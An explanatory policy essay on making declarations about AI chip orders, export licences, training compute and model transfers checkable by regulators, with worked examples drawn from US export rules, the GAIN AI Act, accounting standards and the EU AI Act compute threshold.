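# How to define declarations of chip orders, training runs and model transfers so that regulators can check them

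## What a declaration says, and how a true one can mislead

A declaration is a formal statement of fact or intention that a company or a state gives to a regulator. Tax returns and customs forms are examples. In AI regulation, declarations mostly concern the specialised chips used to build and run AI models, the amount of computation that went into a model, and who has received the chips or the model. Regulators depend on declarations because the evidence is in private order books and guarded buildings.

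A declaration is technically true if it is accurate on some reading but likely to mislead the reader. It is verifiable if someone other than the declarant can use named records or measurements to check whether it is true. Many declarations about chips and models are technically true but not verifiable, mostly because ordinary words such as "order", "pending" and "sold" can be read in more than one way.

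### Who declares what to whom

Chip sellers make declarations to export authorities when they apply for an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a stated recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants licences for advanced AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, sets out what a seller must certify before the bureau will consider, case by case, an application to send Nvidia's H200 or a comparable chip to China. The seller must state how many units it has shipped to customers in the United States, certify that the exports will not delay "existing or new orders" from those customers, describe the buyer's security, and list certain foreign companies that will use the chips remotely.

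AI developers make these declarations to AI regulators. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that gradually set the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

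The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then takes on extra duties. An American executive order of 2023 imposed reporting duties above its own threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that all three approaches relied on compute figures reported by the developers themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

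Operators of data centres, the buildings that house the chips, answer to both kinds of authority. The 2023 order required cloud companies to report very large clusters. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. Much of this information goes through the supplier, which must be able to produce details of the customer checks at a foreign data centre, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the data centre will not provide them, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before going ahead. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will also have to disclose chip imports and power use, according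 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### The stages of a chip order

A chip order passes through many stages, and each leaves a different record.

| Stage | What has happened | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | A buyer asks about price and supply | Correspondence, quotation |
| Letter of intent | The buyer writes that it means to buy, usually without binding itself | Signed letter |
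| Purchase order | The buyer formally requests a stated quantity at a stated price | Numbered purchase order |
| Acceptance | The seller agrees, and a contract exists | Order confirmation |
| Licence application | The seller asks the export authority for permission | Application and certifications |
| Licence | The authority grants permission | Numbered licence |
| Shipment | The goods leave the seller | Waybill, packing list |
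| Customs clearance | The importing country admits the goods | Import entry |
| Delivery | The buyer takes possession | Signed receipt |
| Installation | An operator puts the chips to work in servers | Log of serial numbers |
| Revenue recorded | The seller enters the sale in its accounts | Invoice, ledger entry |

The sequence can vary. A seller may apply for a licence before it has a firm order, and often records revenue before anyone has installed the chips. Stages can also be months apart. In March 2026 Nvidia held purchase orders and American licences for H200 chips that it was only then preparing to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

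Everyday business terms don't match the categories in this table. A chip is most usefully described as on order when the seller has accepted a binding contract for it but has not yet delivered it. A request is pending when the buyer has made it in documented form and nobody has fulfilled, refused or cancelled it by the date in question. A chip is sold when ownership and control have passed to the buyer, though many companies and journalists say "sold" much earlier. "Backlog" is an even looser term for requests that a seller has not met, or cannot meet within normal delivery times, and statutes and company accounts define it differently.

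### The stages of a model

A model has fewer stages, and the records are mostly internal. A planned model may have no records beyond a budget and a reservation of computing time. During training, the developer's systems log each job and save the weights at intervals. The model counts as trained once the developer settles on a final set of weights, although further adjustment is common. It is released when people outside the company can use it, whether they can download the weights or can only send questions to a copy that stays on the developer's machines. It is copied when another party receives the weights, which is the proper meaning of "model transfer". A transfer can take place long before release, or without any release.

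Chips have a similar ambiguity. A company can rent the computing power of chips in somebody else's building without ever taking delivery of one. This is called remote access. The November rule is about this practice but doesn't define the term, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

### "No pending orders from China"

An imaginary firm that sells AI chips has three dealings on its books on 30 June. One Chinese company has signed a letter of intent for 40,000 chips. A second has ordered 20,000, and the firm has accepted the order on condition that it obtains an export licence. Another 10,000 chips are being flown to the Hong Kong affiliate of a third Chinese company. The firm tells its regulator that it has "no pending orders from China".

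The firm can defend an answer of 0. A letter of intent is not an order. The accepted order takes effect only if the licence arrives, so the firm does not yet owe anyone those chips. The order for 10,000 chips is no longer outstanding because the chips have left the warehouse, and it came from Hong Kong in any case.

If an order counts from the moment the seller accepts it, even conditionally, and stops being pending at shipment, the answer is 20,000. If it instead stays pending until delivery, and a Hong Kong affiliate of a Chinese company counts as China, the answer is 30,000. If "orders" includes every documented sign that a Chinese buyer wants chips, the letter of intent also counts and the answer is 70,000. Other combinations of these tests give 10,000 or 60,000.

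Each of these readings is defensible. A production manager deciding how much factory time to book would want to know about all 70,000 chips. A lawyer asked what the firm must deliver today might well say none. The regulator received the lawyer's answer, but it presumably wants to know how much computing power is heading for Chinese companies, so its needs are closer to the production manager's.

Better definitions only partly solve the problem. Under the definition of "on order" given above, the figure is 30,000, provided that a contract that depends on a licence counts as binding. Under the definition of "pending", it is 70,000 if a letter of intent counts as a request and 30,000 if it only expresses interest. So even a careful definition must specify how to treat letters of intent and conditional contracts.

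### Four places where a true statement misleads

Most of the spread in the example comes from the choice of event. Acceptance, shipment and delivery are each documented, and "pending" does not specify which one counts. The January rule has the same gap. The seller must certify that exports to China will not delay "existing or new orders" from American customers, "taking into account normal lead times", but the rule defines neither "order" nor "normal". If an American cloud company has signed a letter of intent and must wait while chips go to China, the seller could honestly certify that no order has been delayed.

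The reporting date matters just as much. If the aircraft lands on 1 July and the affiliate signs for the chips that afternoon, 10,000 chips drop out of every count of undelivered goods. A firm that can choose its reporting date can therefore pick the one that gives the count it prefers. The November rule sets specific dates for one such case. Chips that need a licence only because of that rule may go ahead without one if they were en route on the day it was published and the shipment is complete within 30 days.

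A true statement can also become outdated. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule covers changes of use after export, such as when a data centre that had no Chinese customers at the time of shipment later takes on a large Chinese customer. A regulator who relies on the exporter's original statement a year later would then be wrong about who the customers are, even though the statement was true when it was made.

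The named party can also be ambiguous. "From China" might refer to the address on the purchase order, the place of delivery, the country where the buyer is headquartered, or the home of its ultimate parent. Hong Kong lies outside mainland China's customs border (BGR, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, 2026), so a customs broker has grounds to treat the shipment as bound for somewhere other than China. But American export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster also explain. The invented shipment would count as Chinese under the November rule even if the affiliate were in Frankfurt, because that rule goes by where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

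When export rules depend on both location and ownership, a declaration has to give the chip's location and the recipient's parent company. Under the January rule, for example, an application to export an H200 to a user in China gets case-by-case review, while an application to send the same chip to a Chinese-owned company in most other countries faces a presumption of denial.

The last choices are unit and scope. The firm could report chips, servers, dollars or computing power. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power that can be added up across chips. The November rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A TechCrunch estimate, repeated by The Vanguard USA, puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP each. If the invented firm's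 chips are similar, the 30,000 on order come to about 480 million TPP, forty times the threshold. The firm could also truthfully report the same order as 3,750 eight-chip servers, which would make it seem much smaller.

The choice of unit can decide whether a seller complies. The January rule's introduction caps shipments to China at 50 percent of the product shipped to American customers, but its binding text applies the cap to TPP. The two tests agree for a single chip model, but they can differ if an application covers several models and the seller adds them together. For example, a seller might have shipped 10,000 strong chips of 16,000 TPP and 10,000 weak chips of 4,000 TPP to American customers, and want to send 8,000 of the strong ones to China. That shipment is 40 percent by number of chips, which is under the cap, but 64 percent by TPP (128 million against 200 million), which is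 over it.

A true declaration can mislead through its scope, by leaving items out of the total. If a firm sells only to a distributor, and the distributor holds the orders from Chinese customers, the firm's order book shows no Chinese customer.

AI developers can mislead in the same four ways. "We are not training a model above the threshold" may be true because the run ended yesterday, because the next one starts tomorrow, because a subsidiary is doing the work, or because of what the developer counts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on broad data, whereas the EU AI Act also counts computation used to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP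 in its final run and 2 × 10^24 in the other steps exceeds the EU threshold only if those other steps are counted.

### What a checkable declaration has to fix

Each of these gaps closes if the declarant has to fill in six things:

- the party: who supplies, who receives, who ultimately owns the recipient, and where each of them is;
- the item, by model and technical specification;
- the event that puts a unit into the count, and the event that takes it out;
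- the quantity, in a stated unit;
- the cut-off date, meaning the day and hour as of which the statement is meant to be true;
- the supporting record, by number, and who holds it.

The invented firm would then have to write something like this: "At 17:00 UTC on 30 June, buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, had 30,000 model X chips under accepted contracts and not yet delivered. Of these, 20,000 were awaiting an export licence under order 4471, and 10,000 were in transit under waybill 902. A letter of intent covered a further 40,000." This is longer than the original, but an inspector can look up the order and the waybill.

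Judged by this list, the January rule is strongest in how it describes the item. A seller must report the chip's processing performance, memory and power consumption and explain any change in the specification since launch. Before export, an American laboratory with no stake in the deal must confirm the technical claims on a sample that it picks. The rule is weaker where the seller relies on what others tell it. For instance, the seller must get the list of remote users from the buyer or another party to the transaction who knows about them, so it may report accurately what it was told and still be wrong. Some of the certifications are also promises about future conduct, which no record can confirm when the seller makes them. One is that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users.

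A declaration with all six elements can still be incorrect, meaning that something it states is inaccurate, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something it should include. An inspector can test correctness by checking each line against the document behind it. If the document for order 4471 shows 25,000 chips rather than the number declared, the declaration is incorrect. But checking order 4471 won't reveal order 4472, which the firm left out. To find that, the inspector needs a source that the declarant did not select, such as the customer's books, customs data or the factory's output.

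A declaration of "no pending orders" is hard to check because it lists no orders and so has no supporting documents. The firm is claiming only that it has left nothing out. A regulator can test that claim only by seeing the whole order book and knowing which entries the firm decided not to count.

Outside records are available for some of this. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long, as usable by regulators now. Their main limit is again completeness, since each provider bills only its own customers and no bill covers chips that a developer owns. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme that would check two declarations against each other. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing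 power would verify the notice before granting access.

There are four main views on how regulators should respond. The first is that they should tie every word in a declaration to a commercial document, so that "order" means a numbered purchase order that the seller has accepted. The second is that they should rely on measurements of the chips themselves, because power readings and operation counts leave less room for misleading wording than a letter does. The third, which lawyers used to securities and consumer law tend to prefer, is that there should be a broad duty not to mislead, with penalties heavy enough that nobody gains by looking for a convenient interpretation. The fourth is that governments should ask for less, because detailed declarations are expensive, expose trade secrets and go out of date quickly.

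## The case for tying each word to a commercial document

Whether a purchase order exists is a question of fact. Suppose a rule treats an order as pending from the date on the buyer's numbered purchase order until the buyer signs a delivery note. The lawyer and the production manager at the invented firm would then have to give the regulator the same figure for pending orders, even if they use the word "order" loosely at work.

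Business records are also hard to fake after the fact. People write them to get goods delivered and paid for, usually before any regulator asks about the deal, and the buyer and seller each keep a copy. If a seller deleted an order for 5,000 chips from its own systems, a regulator could still find it by asking the customer, the bank that handled the deposit or the company that booked the freight.

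The best argument for this view is that it would make knowingly false declarations easier to prove. McGuire, assessing the January rule for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, expects the Commerce Department to find it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that any seller's certification was knowingly false. The rule makes sellers certify a judgement about chip supply, and a judgement can be wrong without being a lie. If a seller instead certified that no American purchase order was more than 30 days overdue, one overdue order could disprove the claim, and a copy of that order in the seller's own files would be strong evidence that the seller knew the claim was false.

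### Two drafts of the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was a bill to give American companies the chance to buy advanced AI chips before sellers export them to China and certain other countries. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted an early version, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on 2 September 2025 as amendment SA 3714 to the annual defence bill. On 6 November they and four other senators introduced a revised version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as a separate bill, S. 3150.

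| Clause | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Seller has "no current backlog of requests" from US persons; no definition | Nearly the same words, with a definition |
| Chips it covers | The chip for export, or a "comparable" one | The chip for export, or a comparable one with a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply |
| Offer to American buyers | Notice of the planned sale and its terms, including price and quantity | Public notice that buyers may inquire |
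| What a buyer must do | Ask within 15 business days to buy on those terms | Ask to buy, then take "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days |
| Where requests go | A government portal that displays planned sales and accepts requests | No portal |
| Countries of concern | Countries that the Director of National Intelligence assesses as hosting, or intending to host, certain foreign military or intelligence facilities | Countries on published export-control lists, plus Hong Kong and Macau |

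Under the November definition, a single request from an American buyer is a backlog if it meets two conditions. The buyer must have documented the request in a purchase order, an enforceable contract or some other ordinary commercial format that specifies quantity, price and delivery time. The seller must also have failed to meet the request, or be unable to meet it, within "commercially standard production and delivery lead times".

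The September amendment left the matter to the Commerce Department, which had 90 days to write "metrics and procedures" for judging whether an export would create a backlog, not whether the seller already had one.

Most of the November changes replace a judgement with something a seller can look up. For example, a published list of countries replaces an intelligence assessment that companies couldn't consult. Two other changes reduce the information available to buyers. One removes the portal, and the other spares sellers from having to publish customer identities, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. Commerce could still ask for all of that in private, but an American buyer would know less about the deal on which it was supposed to have first refusal.

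A companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), has almost the same definition, but it requires a "formal request for supply" where the Senate bill accepts "any other format". An email with a quantity, a price and a date would meet the Senate definition, but a seller could argue that it isn't a formal request under the House bill. The House bill also puts the no-backlog condition inside its definition of "right of first refusal". The seller certifies only that it provided that right, so the certification need not contain the word "backlog".

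### Counting five American requests

An invented chip seller wants to export to China. On the day it applies, it has had five dealings with American customers:

- a purchase order for 5,000 chips, which is overdue;
- a purchase order for 8,000, still within the normal lead time;
- an email asking for 3,000 at the list price, with no delivery date;
- a framework agreement for up to 20,000, under which the buyer has not yet called off (that is, actually ordered) any chips;
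- a phone call from a start-up, which the sales desk turned away before anyone wrote an order.

| Request | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue purchase order | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Purchase order within lead time | 0 or 8,000 | 0 if delivery is on schedule |
| Email | 0 or 3,000 | 0 |
| Framework agreement | 0 or 20,000 | 0 |
| Start-up turned away | 0 or an unknown number | 0 |
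| Total | 5,000 to 36,000, plus the start-up | 5,000 |

Under the September amendment, the seller could count only late orders as backlog, which gives 5,000. Many companies use "backlog" for all unfilled firm orders, which gives 13,000. Adding the email brings the total to 16,000, and adding the framework agreement as well brings it to 36,000. The word in the amendment is "requests", not "orders", so a buyer who only telephoned could reasonably be counted too.

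Under the November bill, the backlog is 5,000 chips, though three of the items counted as zero depend on facts not in the summary above. If the seller already knows it will miss the date on the order for 8,000, those chips are backlog today. If someone at the seller replied "confirmed" to the email, there may be an enforceable contract, because under American commercial law an exchange of messages can form one, with a reasonable delivery time implied if the parties set none. If the framework agreement obliges the buyer to take a minimum quantity, that quantity is arguably already under contract. The bill does not specify when the lead time starts, so it would be hard to tell whether those chips were late.

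Both drafts require a yes-or-no certification, so the 5,000 overdue chips block the export either way. If the seller delivers them the night before applying, it can certify under the November bill that it has no backlog, and an inspector can check this against the dates on the purchase orders and delivery notes. Under the September amendment, nobody would know whether the certification was true until Commerce had written its metrics.

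Whether the November definition is right depends on what Congress wanted. The September amendment said that American buyers were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips. The definition covers a buyer whose order is late, but not the start-up, which never got into the queue.

### What became of the bill

The Senate passed its defence bill with a GAIN provision on 9 October 2025. According to Mondaq, the provision by then included a further certification that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with American companies outside their home markets. The House version of the defence bill had no equivalent, and the final law omitted the measure, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. Nvidia had opposed the measure. The separate November bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained on 1 September 2026, according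 to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

Banks' later bill, introduced in April as the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), moves the certification from the seller to the government. At least 30 days before approving a licence, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the export will not harm the availability of chips to Americans, including components such as high-bandwidth memory, and attach its analysis. The bill does not define backlog. In July the Senate included a version in its next defence bill, according to Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the final package, which still had to pass.

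An agency has less reason than a seller to look for a convenient reading. But Commerce has no order book, so it would have to ask sellers which American requests they had not met. Its questionnaire would need a definition of "request", whether or not the statute supplied one.

### The supply certification in the January rule

The ideas in the GAIN AI Act became binding through the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips. Banks has said that the rule includes the Act's core principles, and McGuire finds that it "borrows heavily" from the Act. However, the rule does not use the November definition.

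The test in the GAIN drafts is whether a backlog exists, while the test in the rule is whether an export would delay "existing or new orders" from customers in the United States, which is a question about cause. A purchase order and a delivery note can show that an American order arrived 40 days late, but not that it was late because the seller had sent chips to China. In the example, the overdue order for 5,000 chips would not by itself stop the export under the rule. The order was already late, so the seller would only have to maintain that exporting would not delay it further.

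The condition is also much wider than it first appears. It protects American orders for any of the seller's advanced chips, so a delayed order for a newer model counts against an H200 export. It allows no delay beyond "normal lead times" and sets no closing date for "new orders". In the rule's introduction, the seller certifies that the exports would not cause a delay, but in the binding text it certifies that licensed exports "will not be filled if doing so would result in any delay", which is a promise about every later shipment. However, the condition covers only chips for use in the United States, so the seller may delay an American cloud company's order for a data centre in Norway.

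The seller must also certify that exports will not divert foundry capacity (production at factories that make chips to order) from chips for American users. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold its whole output for 2026, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of what its main customers wanted. CNAS concluded that the condition "seems impossible to credibly meet".

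McGuire concludes that the rule would probably block most or all exports if applied faithfully, and would address none of the concerns behind it if applied loosely. Commerce approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, so it did not apply the strictest reading. But *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that an official told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had been shipped.

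"Normal lead times" gives the seller the most leeway, because suppliers quote longer waits when chips are scarce and those waits soon become normal. Suppose a seller quoted 16 weeks in 2024 and quotes 40 weeks now. An American order that takes 38 weeks is two weeks early by the current figure and 22 weeks late by the old one. The November bill has the same weakness, because "commercially standard" lead times also lengthen in a shortage. To fix this, the rule could measure delay against a documented figure, either the delivery date on the seller's written acceptance of each order or the median wait on orders delivered in a stated earlier year.

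Sellers must back the certification with "necessary supporting data", which is also undefined. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the new policy to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which is too little time for anyone to assemble an order-by-order account of a chip company's American deliveries.

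### The 50 percent cap

The rule caps exports at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers between the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States and the date of the licence application. This cap seems to fit the document view better, because every shipment has a waybill.

Experts describe the cap in different terms. McGuire refers to chips shipped to American customers, CNAS to chips "bought" for use in the United States, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) to chips sold. If an American customer has paid for chips that are still in the seller's warehouse, those chips have been bought and sold but not shipped.

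The rule also does not make clear whether chips that are licensed but not yet exported count towards the allowance. Suppose a seller has shipped 100,000 chips of one model to American customers, so it may export 50,000. It has a licence for 40,000, has exported none of them, and applies for a licence for another 30,000. The seller passes if only exported chips count, because the new licence would bring the total to 30,000, but fails if licensed chips count as well, because the total would be 70,000.

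The text supports both answers. The cap applies to performance "exported", and a licence is not an export. But the seller must show that exports "will be no more than 50 percent" of American shipments, and a seller that plans to use both licences knows its exports will total 70,000.

Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 give some evidence of how Commerce reads the clause. CNAS estimated that AMD's worldwide sales of the MI325X, its nearest equivalent to the H200, matched 97,000 H200s by the end of 2025. If 85 percent went to American users, as CNAS assumes, the cap would allow AMD to export the equivalent of about 41,000. Yet Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that the records include three AMD approvals of roughly 75,000 chips each, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for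 DiDi. To export all 225,000 within the cap, AMD would have had to ship 450,000 to American customers, more than four times the CNAS estimate of its worldwide sales, even if each AMD chip counts as only one H200.

The estimate may be far too low, and AMD may have sold many more chips in early 2026. Some of the approvals may also be for other models. If neither is true, Commerce must be approving quantities on the basis that the cap applies only when chips ship. The label on the entries, "Approved, not shipped", reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), fits that explanation. In that case the approvals don't show how many chips the rule allows, and somebody has to keep a running total at the border. Nvidia's approvals don't settle the matter, because they total at most about 655,000, which could fall within the H200 cap that CNAS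 put at up to 850,000.

A short amendment would remove the doubt by requiring a count of chips already exported plus chips under unexpired licences, as of the application date. Both figures come from numbered documents, and the government itself issued the licences.

### How accountants define a sale and a backlog

Listed companies must tell investors much the same things an export authority wants to know, and accountants have spent decades working on the definitions. The international revenue standard, IFRS 15, and its American counterpart, Topic 606, share most of their wording.

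Both start with the contract. The parties must have approved it and committed themselves to it, each side's rights and the payment terms must be identifiable, the deal must have commercial substance, and it must be probable that the seller will collect its money. An agreement, such as a purchase order, doesn't count as a contract if each side can still cancel it without compensation before either has performed. A framework agreement with no minimum purchase generally creates no obligation to supply chips until the buyer orders some.

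For contracts that pass, a company must disclose its remaining performance obligations, which are the total price of what it has promised customers but not yet delivered at the reporting date. This is close to "on order", but measured in money instead of chips. A large exemption lets a company leave out any contract that, when signed, was expected to last one year or less. If the invented seller charges $30,000 a chip and has accepted both purchase orders, it owes customers $390 million of chips. If it expected to deliver them within nine months, it can leave out the whole amount.

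The revenue standards do not define "backlog". The US Securities and Exchange Commission used to list the dollar amount of "backlog orders believed to be firm" among the things companies should describe. In 2020 it dropped that item and left companies to disclose whatever is material to investors. Companies that still publish a backlog choose their own definition.

A regulator could make good use of these figures because a company wants investors to see a large backlog and an export authority to see none. But the two statements can conflict even when both are true, because one covers all firm orders and the other only late ones. The invented seller could tell investors that it had a backlog of 13,000 chips and, once it had delivered the overdue 5,000, certify to Commerce under the November bill that it had no backlog. To compare the two statements, the regulator needs the order numbers behind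 each.

The standards are more exact about sales. A company records revenue when the customer gains control of the goods, meaning that the customer can direct their use and receive substantially all of their remaining benefits. The signs of control are that the seller has a right to payment and that the customer has legal title and physical possession, bears the main risks and rewards of ownership, and has accepted the goods. No single sign is decisive. Control of a crate of chips may pass at the seller's loading dock or at the customer's door, depending on the delivery terms.

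Control can even pass while the seller still has the goods, in what accountants call a bill-and-hold arrangement. There must be a real reason for the arrangement, such as a request from a customer whose building isn't ready. The seller must identify the goods separately as the customer's, have them ready to deliver, and be unable to use them or send them to anyone else. If an American cloud company has bought 10,000 chips on these terms, they are sold but not shipped, so under the wording of the January rule they add nothing to the allowance for China. If Commerce accepted sales figures instead, they would add 5,000 chips.

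Auditors can check much of this. They trace entries in the sales ledger back to purchase orders, waybills and signed receipts to test whether recorded sales happened. They also trace shipping records forward to the ledger to find sales the company left out. They look at deliveries just before and just after the reporting date, in case someone has moved a sale into the wrong period, and they write to customers to confirm balances and terms. The disclosure of remaining performance obligations is part of the audited accounts, but auditors generally read a backlog figure elsewhere in an annual report only for conflicts with those accounts.

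An ordinary audit is still too coarse for export control. Auditors work from samples and look for errors large enough to matter to investors. The overdue order for 5,000 chips is worth $150 million, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue at a company with $200 billion in sales. A regulator would do better to have an accounting firm carry out a fixed list of checks, such as matching every American purchase order open on the cut-off date to its promised and actual delivery dates. Accountants already do this kind of work, and report what they find without giving an opinion on the company as a whole.

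### Who controls the paperwork

Accountants can only match purchase orders that someone has written down. In the example, the start-up adds nothing to the November count because the sales desk turned it away by telephone. A seller that wanted a clean certification could keep more demand out of the count in similar ways. It could stop taking orders once it had sold the year's output, allocate chips verbally, and move its large customers onto framework agreements with no fixed quantities. The backlog would then be zero even during a shortage, although every document was genuine.

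Buyers can manipulate the backlog too, because a buyer writes its own purchase order and the November bill counts the order even if the seller hasn't accepted it. An American company that wanted to keep chips from a Chinese rival could order 50,000 at a price no seller would take, wait for the standard lead time to pass, and cite the unfilled order as backlog. The bill requires Commerce to write rules for first-refusal requests that buyers don't make in good faith, but it has no such provision for backlog. Counting only orders that the seller has accepted would stop this, but it would also let the seller decide which orders count.

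The regulator would struggle to notice either tactic. IAPS found that the Bureau of Industry and Security can check the January certification on delays only if customers with late orders complain and can show a link to exports. Diverted factory capacity is even harder for the bureau to detect, because it cannot see the foundries' order books and the foundries have no reason to share them.

The portal in the September amendment would have helped here by letting American buyers lodge their requests with the government, which would have given Commerce a dated record that the seller did not write and could not lose. Congress never had a draft with both the portal and the November definition. A bill that combined them, and that counted a request only if it matched the seller's published price and normal terms, would deal with the telephone refusals and most of the sham orders. It would still depend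 on buyers coming forward, and a start-up hoping for a place in next year's allocation has good reason not to report its supplier.

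## The case for measuring hardware instead of trusting words

Training a large AI model requires running thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips draw power however the developer describes the project. This makes a training run harder to hide than a request for chips, which a seller can keep out of its order book by not writing it down. But training runs leave less outside paperwork than chip sales, because a company that trains a model on its own chips may hold the only records.

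People who favour measurement therefore want declarations to state quantities that an outsider can recompute. An inspector can test much of the statement "we ran 6,000 chips of model X in building Y for 60 days from 1 March, at 40 percent of their peak speed", but none of "we have not trained a model of concern". The manufacturer knows how many chips it delivered and the electricity company knows how much power the building used, so comparing the developer's figures with theirs could expose a false one. The figures also limit how much computation the developer could have done. If each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, 6,000 of them can perform no more than about 3.1 × 10^25 in 60 days, however the developer defines a training run.

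### Two estimates of training compute

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain two ways to estimate how much computation went into a model. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. In practice, chips run well below this speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve, typically 20 to 60 percent when training language models.

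The parameter method starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in a training step. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error, takes about four. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction.

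The parameter formula leaves out some of the computation, including a part that grows with the length of the training passages. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation that includes the missing computation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is only about 6 percent too low. Meta trained that model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and the error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

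The Llama check compares a simple and a detailed version of the parameter method, so it doesn't test the hardware method. Erben and colleagues compare the parameter and hardware methods on 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate both, and find that the results typically differ by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed within a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

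The hardware method can also give wrong figures. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed would declare about half the true figure. A declaration of peak speed therefore has to name the number format. If jobs in different formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues would use the peak speed of the smallest format, which errs on the high side.

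### A model near the European threshold

Suppose the developer with 6,000 chips used them for 60 days to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so the hardware method gives 6,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million × 0.4, or about 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter method gives 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between the two estimates.

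The estimates differ by a factor of 1.38, an ordinary gap for these methods that can arise without anyone lying or making a mistake. The rule the regulator applies then determines whether the model counts as posing systemic risk.

| Rule | Figure | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware method decides | 1.24 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Parameter method decides | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes, just |
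| Developer chooses | Either | Depends on the choice |

Europe has adopted the last rule. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows any method of estimation, provided that the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. The Commission published the guidelines two weeks before developers' duties under the AI Act took effect.

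Whether the 30 percent margin covers both estimates depends on which one the developer starts from. The margin around the hardware estimate runs from 0.87 to 1.62 × 10^25, which includes the parameter estimate of 9 × 10^24. The same margin around the parameter estimate only reaches 1.17 × 10^25, which is below the hardware estimate. A developer that had made both calculations would need a reason to think the hardware figure was too high before it could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith. It might well have one, since chips often repeat operations and the guidelines do not require the developer to count some of the repeats.

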